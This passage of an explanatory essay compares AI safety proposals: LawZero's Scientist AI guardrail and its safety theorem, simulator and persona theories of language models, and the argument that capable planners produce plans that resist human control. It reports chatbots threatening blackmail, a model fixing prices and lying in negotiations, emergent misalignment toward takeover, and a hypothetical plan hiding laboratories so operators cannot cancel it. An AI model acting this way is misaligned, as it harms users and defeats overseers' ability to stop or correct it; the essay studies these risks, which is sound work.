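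The guardrail favors some outcomes over others. LawZero accepts this because the preference is in a rule that people wrote and can inspect, while *Q* only supplies the probabilities. The scaffold may also choose among forecasts that would each come true if published, a problem discussed in a later section.

Withholding an answer is safe only if the lack of an answer causes no harm. That is usually true of a research assistant, but a patient could die if a system advising an emergency room refused to answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

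Small risks can also build up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.41 and the increases added up, each answer would pass the test but the harm would become almost certain. So the designers must also set a limit on the total increase over the system's whole deployment. The test on single answers doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within that limit, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to the builders of a real system to show that it does.

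### Consequence invariance

The restriction on training, called consequence invariance, forbids rewarding or penalising the Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. It applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions of the network.

| Training practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Penalise a toxicity estimate for departing from what the existing data support | Yes |
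| Reward answers that users rate highly | No |
| Reward forecasts that led to higher profits | No |
| Keep the saved version that scores best on the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Keep the saved version whose forecasts turned out best after release | No |
| Ask what would happen if the system answered "70%" | Yes |
| Record what happened after release, and add it to a larger dataset for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary data |

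This rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the results of the model's actions. Fornasiere and colleagues say it also rules out training a system to improve its expected future performance. The rule even forbids rewarding forecasts for coming true after release, because that would restore the incentive to make the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine the set of all possible complete histories of the world. A shuffle σ swaps histories around while leaving the past as it is and preserving the prior probability of every event. For example, σ might swap every history in which a future coin lands heads with a matching one in which it lands tails. Write σ*Q* for the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer its shuffled version. Then, for every such shuffle:

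- a predictor is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) for every question that the shuffle turns into another permitted question
- an objective *J* is consequence-invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)
- a training process ν is consequence-invariant if ν(σ*Q*ₜ | σ*Q*ₜ₋₁) = ν(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁), so that a training step is equally likely before and after the shuffle

Swapping two equally likely futures should make no difference to training unless training is biased toward one of them. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself has this property. They require it of the objective and the training process, but not of a half-trained predictor, which will inevitably make some errors that favour one future over another.

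One of their examples shows what consequence invariance would prevent in a finished predictor. A counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the system announces any probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will rise, that becomes the true probability. A system that wanted the counter to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. But the setup stays the same if up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5. It therefore can't steer the counter to 10 from both positions.

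The predictor could, however, steer the counter to zero. Announcing 25% at +5 and 75% at −5 satisfies the mirror rule, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the amount of protection depends on how many symmetries exchange a given outcome for a different one, which they do not analyse. This is a serious limitation, because the mirror image of a coup is much less clear than that of a counter at 10.

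They also say that testing a system for the formal property from the outside would be difficult, and that the property's exact relationship to the plain-language rule needs more study. The plain-language rule may be more useful in practice, because an auditor can read the training code and look for forbidden rewards.

### The safety theorem

Training could still produce a predictor that steers the world, even without a reward for doing so. Many different networks fit the data about equally well, and training might find a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance of this.

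They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the limit for the whole deployment. Their theorem says that, at any step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, they group predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one band before training, when the networks are randomly initialised. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

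The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is no protection by itself, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training still finds them. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the bands to compare only predictors that fit about equally well, which isolates the question of whether training favours the dangerous ones.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band (R_shell = 10⁻¹²), and that training multiplies that share by at most a thousand. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most 10³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a hundred billion, the bound would be 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.1, or one in ten. The true chance might still be much lower, but the theorem would no longer be reassuring.

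After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands can't be higher than that. The proof takes a few lines, but it is difficult to show that the two factors are small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 conversational turns each, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 responses. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

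Independence matters as much here as it did for Drexler's ten toxicity checkers. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A later section covers whether dangerous predictors are that rare.

Their argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. They compare a predictor that brings about a complicated harm to a needle in a haystack. Training could reliably find such a predictor only with a signal of how close it was, and consequence-invariant training doesn't provide one. Training could still move towards dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that it favours for other reasons. One way to look for this would be to compare networks with similar losses and test whether features visible to training, such as the size of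 updates, predict which networks are dangerous.

Researchers cannot calculate either factor directly for a realistic system. They could refute the claim that R_shell is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it, since the search might have missed them. The theorem is therefore better read as a precise account of what would have to be true for a system to be safe than as evidence that a particular system is.

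Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough compute, *Q* approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. This argument doesn't require C_bad, but it applies only in the limit, whereas the theorem is supposed to cover the imperfect predictors that people would build.

### What the argument leaves out

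The safety argument covers only the risk that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had a hidden goal. If a chemist used a predictor with no such goal to help make a poison, the theorem would not count that as a failure. The argument also leaves out errors that don't form a pattern, such as recommending a fatal dose to a patient because the system had too little data.

It also does not cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, although the design allows a scaffold to run searches and use other tools. Bengio and colleagues also leave aside interactions between several predictors, attacks that trick the system with malicious inputs, and people who choose the prior or the data so that even an honest posterior causes harm.

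A subtler exclusion is knowledge that the model can't put into words. For instance, a network might have learned a pattern that distinguishes failing bridges from sound ones, but be unable to express it in a sentence. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps when the relevant reasoning can be put into sentences. When it can't, Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a pattern of wrong safety judgments, which the theorem is supposed to make unlikely. This part of the argument is therefore only as strong as the case that the two factors are small.

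Several of these limits also appear in LawZero's announcement of the paper, titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero also claims there that accuracy and safety don't trade off. This is reasonable for the one risk the theorem covers, because a predictor closer to the posterior has less room to deceive anyone. It doesn't hold for misuse, since a more accurate predictor would also be more useful to a poisoner.

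### Objections to the design

One objection is that nobody has specified how to do contextualization. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the process but do not provide an algorithm. Text on the internet isn't labeled as measurement or claim, and the two are often hard to tell apart. A hospital record that says "the patient improved" might be an observation or just a hopeful doctor's opinion.

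Their own examples show how hard it is to separate facts from claims. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but elsewhere they say that scientific theories should count as claims, so that the system doesn't have to accept the current consensus. It is not obvious which rule makes this sentence a fact. They reply that the process should treat doubtful cases as claims and that people should check the data for suspicious records. This would keep many falsehoods out of the factual records, but also leave fewer facts to learn from.

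The system might not learn what "true" means, however. Outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, most of the data would be claims. A predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as a statement about the world in chemistry, but as "educated people say X" in history or politics, where it would be imitating people again.

Bengio and colleagues answer that training will give the system practice with factual statements in every subject, because "X is true" is always among the candidate explanations for a claim. They also argue that a statement has to fit with its translations, its logical consequences and any relevant measurements, so a system that gave it a different meaning would usually explain the data less well. This reply is good where people disagree or someone has taken measurements, but weaker where everybody repeats the same untested belief, because "X is true" and "people believe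 X" then predict nearly the same records. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of this step as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system answers paraphrases consistently and whether it can tell a claim from a fact in subjects where it has seen few facts.

Moral claims raise a further difficulty because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. The system can record that someone said "torture is wrong" without settling that question. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would discover moral truths, and people would still have to decide which harms the guardrail should prevent.

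Another objection is that, in the theorem, a predictor's safety is assessed against the posterior *P*ₙ and not against reality. Suppose a compound harms most patients through a mechanism for which the data contain no evidence, and the posterior probability of harm is 1%. A perfect *Q* would also output 1%, the guardrail might release that answer, and *Q* would still count as safe under the theorem.

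Bengio and colleagues accept this and treat the quality of the data as a separate question. Human scientists also depend on the quality of their data, so this isn't a special reason to distrust the Scientist AI. A posterior that reflects the evidence should also be uncertain about unfamiliar compounds, which would make the guardrail more cautious. But a hospital needs to know whether the drug is harmful, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

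### How far LawZero has built it

LawZero has not yet shown that the design works. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their paper, and LawZero has not presented a trained Scientist AI predictor in its other publications on the design. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales.

LawZero lists one experimental paper among its research, but it concerns existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out some of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. They tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell blanking from noise.

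This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out activity during training, so a model that notices the blanking might be able to tell when it is being trained. But the result doesn't show that contextualization works or that *Q* would be honest.

LawZero is small compared with the companies whose systems it hopes to check. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its managers had not settled on a final product. Their immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and one manager also hoped to build LawZero's methods into other companies' systems.

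A guardrail is a sensible first product because it would be useful even if LawZero never built a complete scientific predictor. But the quickest way to build a guardrail might be to adapt an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. The safety argument would not automatically apply to an adapted model, because it assumes a predictor that starts from random settings. Bengio and colleagues do suggest adapting a language model as an experiment, to see whether their training makes it safer or more accurate than usual.

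Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computing power. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components of the Scientist AI at scale.

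## The case for simulators that imitate agents without being agents

LawZero wants to train its predictor from scratch because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their drives. Supporters of simulators worry less about this. They argue that a model can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead, and that people can get useful work from it by choosing what it imitates. Their proposal is also closer to existing practice, since companies already train a text predictor as the first stage of building a chatbot.

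### How predicting text leads to imitating people

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it assigns every possible next token a probability, *P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁…*w*ₙ). During pre-training, the developer runs the model on a vast amount of human writing and adjusts it to give more probability to the token that came next. Researchers call the result a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

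This procedure doesn't include aims, but the people who wrote the text had them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. A model is unlikely to predict that unless it keeps track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good predictor must also represent some of the world around the writer. For example, a doctor's notes depend on what is wrong with the patient, so a model needs some idea of that to predict the notes well.

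Pre-training doesn't reward a model for steering text towards something predictable, because the next token is already in the dataset. AlphaGo learned partly from the results of games it played, whereas a base model's pre-training doesn't use text the model itself has written.

### The model and its characters

The word "simulator" comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who distinguished the model from the characters it produces, called simulacra. One simulator can produce both the detective and the murderer in a scene, and it will write the murderer's arrest as readily as his escape. Hubinger and colleagues accept Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can imitate agents with any aims. Getting better at prediction therefore doesn't push the model towards any particular aim.

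*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on this distinction to explain chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by giving it a script that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample conversation. The model then continues the script as such an assistant would. The paper calls this role-play, but adds that the model is more like an improviser than an actor, who usually knows the part in advance. The model starts with a range of characters that fit the text and narrows the range as the conversation goes on.

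Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers that are consistent with each other. Suppose its answers so far fit a spoon, a key and a watch. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say it was thinking of a spoon, but if the player regenerates that reply, it might say a key. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by writing its choice in hidden notes at the start. Many current models do write such notes before answering, so they can commit to a plan in a way the game doesn't capture.

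This account also explains some alarming behaviour without assuming that the model is secretly scheming. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail one user and declared its love for another. Rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock characters in human writing, and a long conversation can lead a model to play one. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model has no true voice for people to expose by provoking these outbursts. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, even simulated ones.

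They concede that the distinction matters less once role-play affects the world. If a chatbot can send email, a person it blackmails faces the same threat whether the model wanted to blackmail them or only imitated a blackmailer.

### Choosing what the model continues

The case for safety rests on the hope that the model has no goal that carries over from one conversation to the next. A scheming character would last only as long as its text, and it couldn't count on another character to finish the scheme. If so, whoever chooses the opening text also chooses which aims, if any, the simulated characters have. For example, someone who wants a new drug could have the model continue the notebook of an honest and brilliant chemist.

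Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning, because the opening text works as evidence about the world it came from. They demonstrate its effect with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting an AI's aims to match what people want), it wrote that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title would. When they labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The solution wasn't real, but the example shows that the model was predicting a document rather than doing its best to solve the problem.

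More ambitiously, one could ask a model for research from the future. Suppose a researcher in October 2026 gives a very capable base model the title page of a paper dated October 2036. The paper claims to solve the alignment problem, and respected scientists have endorsed it. The researcher hopes the model will predict ten years of progress and write down the result.

The model might instead predict what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2036. GPT-3.5 seemed to do this, and it often judged news articles with future dates to be inauthentic. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date would look as reliable as a past one. They think developers could probably solve this problem, but solving it would make a worse one possible.

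### Why the likeliest author may be a misaligned AI

To continue the paper, the model has to infer who wrote it, and by 2036 the author might not be human. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible worlds, assuming the model has already ruled out fiction and jokes. A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with what people want.

| Who does the leading research in 2036 | Probability before seeing the title page | Chance that such a paper appears | Product | Probability after seeing it |
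|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | 10% |
| AI that shares people's aims | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 30% |
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 60% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 6.7%. People rarely solve such a hard problem, so the paper is unlikely in the first world. A misaligned AI only needs to publish something that convinces scientists, whether or not it is a real solution, and it may have a strong motive to do so. Seeing the title page therefore raises the probability of a misaligned author from 10% to 60%.

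The model then predicts what that author would write. This could be an excellent paper with a subtle flaw, so that anyone who followed its advice would build an AI that served the author. The model is doing the task the researcher gave it without aiming for this outcome, and a more accurate model would imitate the author better.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the request to an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. They also report that GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already trained this version to follow instructions and may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

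A model that is not superintelligent can only guess what a superintelligence would write, so its deception might be clumsy. Hubinger and colleagues reply that it would still be foolish to take advice from a human expert who was doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence. Their reply is convincing for a research paper that people intend to follow, but less so for code that they can test before using.

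The method also works less well when the risk is higher, because the model will probably predict a trustworthy author if misaligned AI is unlikely in the real future and a dangerous one if it is likely. Conditioning reduces the overall risk only if people can ask the model about a world that is safer than their own.

### The remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to describe a future without advanced AI. The prompt could include fictional news reports of a nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories but spared a group of alignment researchers, who then worked undisturbed for decades.

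A prompt can include only observations, such as news reports, which a powerful AI could fake. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and would fake the reports. The probability of fakery rises to about 9% if the reported events had a 1 in 100 chance of happening naturally, and to about 91% if they had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Fakery therefore becomes a more likely explanation as the reported events become less plausible. Choosing a nearer date doesn't necessarily help, because people are even less likely to produce a full solution by next year.

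Training a model only on old text would lower the probability it assigns to a superintelligence already existing, but the model would lack recent science. If developers include recent text and ask about an alternative past, the training data will contain evidence that this past didn't happen, and the model may treat the request as fiction or manipulation.

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI author. A few missed documents might be enough to prevent this. Even a perfect filter would keep text written by people whom an AI had manipulated.

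A researcher could also accept that the author may be an AI and use the prompt to make a good one more likely. For example, the prompt could say that every major company had adopted a safer method of building AI. But the researcher would have to know which method was safer, and could then argue for using it in the real world. Hubinger and colleagues think this is more useful as a backup than as the main plan. They are also doubtful about accepting only proofs that a computer can check, because people can't express most of what they want from AI in that form.

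Splitting the work into many small requests makes each one more plausible. For example, a hundred prompts could each ask for one month of ordinary research. But if each had an independent 1% chance of producing a misaligned author, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers also couldn't safely feed the results into a second round, since a large body of research that appeared overnight would look like the work of an AI.

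The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a less impressive paper. If the title page described a competent but ordinary paper that was equally likely in all three worlds, the probability of a misaligned author would stay at 10%. Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to work up to roughly the level of the best work any group of humans could produce, and to fail beyond that.

This is a severe limit for a proposal about superhuman AI, though it still allows a lot of progress. A simulated institute of excellent chemists working for fifty years might discover many drugs. But the most plausible author of something no human institute could produce is an AI, and the method offers no safe way to request it.

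### Models with heavy training after prediction

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which few people use. After pre-training, companies post-train their models by rewarding answers that are helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues argue that a post-trained model is still simulating a character. In their account, pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

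On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant gives a certain answer in an example, the model becomes more likely to portray the kind of character who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour changes its behaviour broadly.

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a small dataset, to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely to be malicious than a good programmer is, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible.

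A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it. The models no longer became broadly misaligned, presumably because a helpful assistant might write insecure code when asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully. If the code itself had caused the misalignment, changing the requests should have made little difference.

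There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

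Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect was broad but worse on some questions than on others. They could predict much of this variation from the model's activity on the question alone, before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. These results suggest that narrow training redirects something the model already has, but they don't show that this something is a character.

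Emergent misalignment therefore fits the claim that aims belong to the character rather than the model. But it also weakens the hope that simulators can be safe, since developers may not know which character they are selecting. In Betley's experiment, the fine-tuning data contained only code, and the malicious character came from the model.

### Whether only the Assistant has aims

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character explains everything a chatbot does. They describe two extreme views. In the operating system view, the model only runs the simulation, and any aims belong to the characters. In the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the model has alien aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

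They also describe an intermediate case, the router. If a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking, the model might learn a simple rule that switches to a different character whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue attention even if none of the characters wanted it, so a list of each character's aims could miss an aim of the system.

Some evidence counts against the shoggoth, the idea that a model has aims of its own behind the Assistant character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. If the model had strong aims of its own, we might expect some sign of them when it isn't playing the Assistant.

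Another experiment makes the strict form of the operating system view harder to defend. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant has to solve an easy probability problem, and if it lands tails, it has to help poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

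A neutral predictor would give the two results about the same probability, and the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically did so across 50 variations of the test. The trained model favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, even though it was writing the user's words. So post-training had created a preference that affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Since this preference matched the Assistant's, it isn't necessarily a sign of a second, hidden set of aims, but it does show that a developer can't assume the rest of the simulation will stay neutral.

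Heavier training could also produce goals that don't come from an imitated character. Networks that start from random settings can learn to play superhuman Go by reinforcement learning alone, and their goal-directedness can't come from imitating a character because they have never read about any. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training usually reuses characters because the model has already learned them and they fit the task well, but they accept that enough reinforcement learning could create goals of another kind. They noticed no decline in the usefulness of their account during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they call this an intuitive impression, not a measurement. A later section examines whether training can put such goals in the underlying model.

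### Whether imitation brings human drives with it

LawZero still objects that an AI that imitates people also acquires their drives. Bengio and colleagues say chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and endorse their dangerous beliefs are a current example of misaligned AI.

Supporters of simulators can agree that the characters have human drives and still deny that the model does. This defence works well for a model that writes novels but less well for an agent, because the character's choices become the system's actions. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as an unscrupulous human manager might. In a real business, customers would have paid the higher prices whether or not the model had aims of its own.

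Human writing also includes many frightening stories about AI. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal, so the model probably learned it from pretraining text. However, they supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result doesn't show that Claude had one without that prompt.

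LawZero would use contextualization to avoid the problem, whereas Anthropic prefers to give the model better examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI behaviour to the pre-training text. Descriptions of bad behaviour made the finished assistant worse, and descriptions of good behaviour made it better.

Stories about admirable people won't teach an AI everything it needs to be safe. Few human characters are comfortable with being switched off or having their personality rewritten, so Marks and colleagues suggest that developers write new stories about AI systems that are comfortable with both. Those stories would have to compete with a great many existing ones in which people, and machines modelled on people, fight to stay alive.

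## The case that solving hard problems brings goal-pursuit with it

Imitating people is one way an AI might come to resist being switched off, but according to an older argument, a machine that was good enough at planning could be dangerous even if it had picked up no human drives. Plans that reliably achieve difficult goals tend to include ways of dealing with anyone who gets in the way, so a machine that found such plans could do harm without wanting anything.

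### Karnofsky's map program

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, arguing in part that it had neglected tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver ignore it. Karnofsky thought a far more powerful AI could work this way, doing the same calculation as an agent but leaving the action to a person.

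Yudkowsky replied that finding a good plan is already the dangerous part. A map program can use a simple measure, journey time, because that covers most of what a driver wants, and the driver can easily see whether a route is sensible. A plan for curing cancer would have too many effects for anyone to check, so the program would have to decide which ones to mention.

Like a chess engine, Google Maps is safe because it considers so few options. It only compares routes, so it will never suggest having the police close the streets to everyone else. A planner for curing cancer would have to consider many more options, and some of them would involve people.

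### The argument from planning

A fuller version of the argument comes from a long online conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky in September 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two, and Soares moderated. Yudkowsky did not set his argument out as a list, but it has roughly four premises:

1. Solving a hard new problem requires a search over possible plans, because nobody knows the right steps in advance.
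2. A search that is good at finding plans that work will find plans that steer around obstacles.
3. People who might stop or redirect the project are one such obstacle.
4. It makes little difference to the danger whether the machine or a person carries out the plan.

If all four are true, a system that can solve hard problems will by default produce plans that resist human control, whether or not the system has aims of its own. Yudkowsky stresses "by default" because he thinks a safe planner is possible in principle, but that the first methods developers find probably won't produce one. He compares the task to building a program that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Someone who understood driving programs thoroughly could perhaps build it, but ordinary training on red cars would also teach the program to drive blue cars.

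*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, defends the first premise in detail. A person can bake a cake by following exact instructions or by working out the steps alone. Curing cancer is like the second case, on a huge scale. People can describe success, for example as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but they can't list the steps. The obstacles will be new and varied, so a system can't have memorised a response to each one and has to work out responses as it goes. The only thing the good responses have in common is that they lead to the cure.

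Ngo wondered whether a system could produce plans through something more like pattern recognition, much as the visual cortex recognises a cat without comparing plans. Yudkowsky answered that no animal consists only of a visual cortex, and that a plan is a path to a chosen outcome however the system produced it. He also pointed out that the search may have happened earlier, during learning. A cat doesn't think far ahead, but each success or failure at catching mice adjusts its brain a little, until its movements tend to result in a catch. Someone who inspected a trained planner for a search process might likewise find none, because the search had already happened during training.

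For the second premise, Soares compares a good plan to a laser, because its actions support each other much as a laser's light waves move in step. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then those apples for four oranges wastes an orange. A plan without such waste looks as if a consistent set of preferences had produced it. A good plan also has to cope with surprises. Soares imagines a plan for starting a company that would make the owner rich almost every time. Such a plan would need methods for analysing unforeseen competitors and putting pressure on their weak points.

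A plan that covered every possible result in advance would be too long to write down. If a research project needed 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, the plan would have 10²⁰ branches. Soares made a similar point in a comment on the forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), which discusses the dispute. Any plan of a manageable length has to include something that looks at each result and works out what to do next. This could be an AI, or people who ask an AI for a new plan every week. Soares thinks both arrangements steer towards an outcome if they work.

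He also uses the laser to explain the third premise. To hit a distant target, a plan has to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. Shutting down the AI is like fog, and changing its goal is like a mirror. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these two. Yudkowsky liked this analogy, and recalled a workshop where people spent several days trying to describe a powerful system that would let its operators shut it down, but every proposal failed. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, though they could easily have missed a solution.

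On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs tiny machines out of biological molecules. He saw no obvious difference in safety between an AI that sends its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose operators read them and retype them into an email. This is convincing for DNA sequences, which the operators can't evaluate, but less so for a plan in plain English, because most people would notice a step such as bribing a regulator.

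Ngo suggested training a system to give only a short, general description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a program that safely told Ngo to save the world, but that this advice would be useless. A plan helps only if it contains something people couldn't have worked out themselves, and he thinks the danger grows with the amount of work the AI had to do. Yet some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer may be able to verify in seconds a mathematical proof that took centuries to discover.

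### A planner that wants nothing

Raemon's post, a fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, presents the argument without assuming a scheming machine. It describes a hypothetical list of all the plans that could cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one. In the post, Wentworth says that most of the plans that might work would still involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal that is simple to describe, whereas specifying what people care about takes a lot of information.

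Suppose a charity asks a planner for a ten-year research programme to cure a cancer. The planner compares a million plans. For each one, it multiplies the chance that the science works by the chance that nobody stops the programme first, then prints the plans in order of the result. It would do the same calculation even if the charity never used the list.

| Plan | Science works | Nobody stops it | Chance of success |
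|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan that leaves the charity free to cancel | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Same research, plus hidden laboratories and contracts that the charity can't end | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The plan with the hidden laboratories ranks first. The planner has no wish to avoid interruption and has correctly answered the question it was given. But if the charity followed that plan, it would set up a programme it could not stop.

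The result depends heavily on the numbers, however. If there were a 10% chance that someone would discover the hidden laboratories and shut everything down, the second plan would score 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.87, and the honest plan would win. If the charity had only a 1% chance of cancelling, the honest plan would score 0.97 as well, so hiding anything would gain nothing. The argument therefore works best for planners that are good enough at deception to get away with it, and for projects that people might well want to stop.

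Defenders of non-agentic AI hope it can lack desires, self-reflection and consequentialist reasoning. The planner in the example has no desires in the ordinary sense, but the argument still gives reason to doubt that a more capable system could work without any of the three.

### Whether a capable system could lack desires

In 2023 Soares argued that an AI's ability to succeed at long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting things in a behavioural sense. A system wants something in this sense if it keeps finding ways to reach the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

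Yudkowsky had used a similar idea in a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander. In their example, an ordinary blender may be very good at blending apples, but blending apples isn't its goal. A different blender might spit out oranges, push itself off the counter, break into the place where its owner stores the apples and blend them. If it did this in several different houses, Yudkowsky would say it was probably pursuing something. By this test, he thought the language model GPT-2 was far less goal-directed than a person, and he counted AlphaGo as goal-directed only within Go.

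If wanting means this, Soares's claim is hard to deny, because a ten-year project will meet unexpected obstacles and a system can only succeed by getting around them. But the claim is also less alarming. A system that keeps steering towards a cancer cure "wants" a cure, but it doesn't follow that it wants to go on existing after the project ends or to stop people from cancelling it. Those conclusions also require the third premise.

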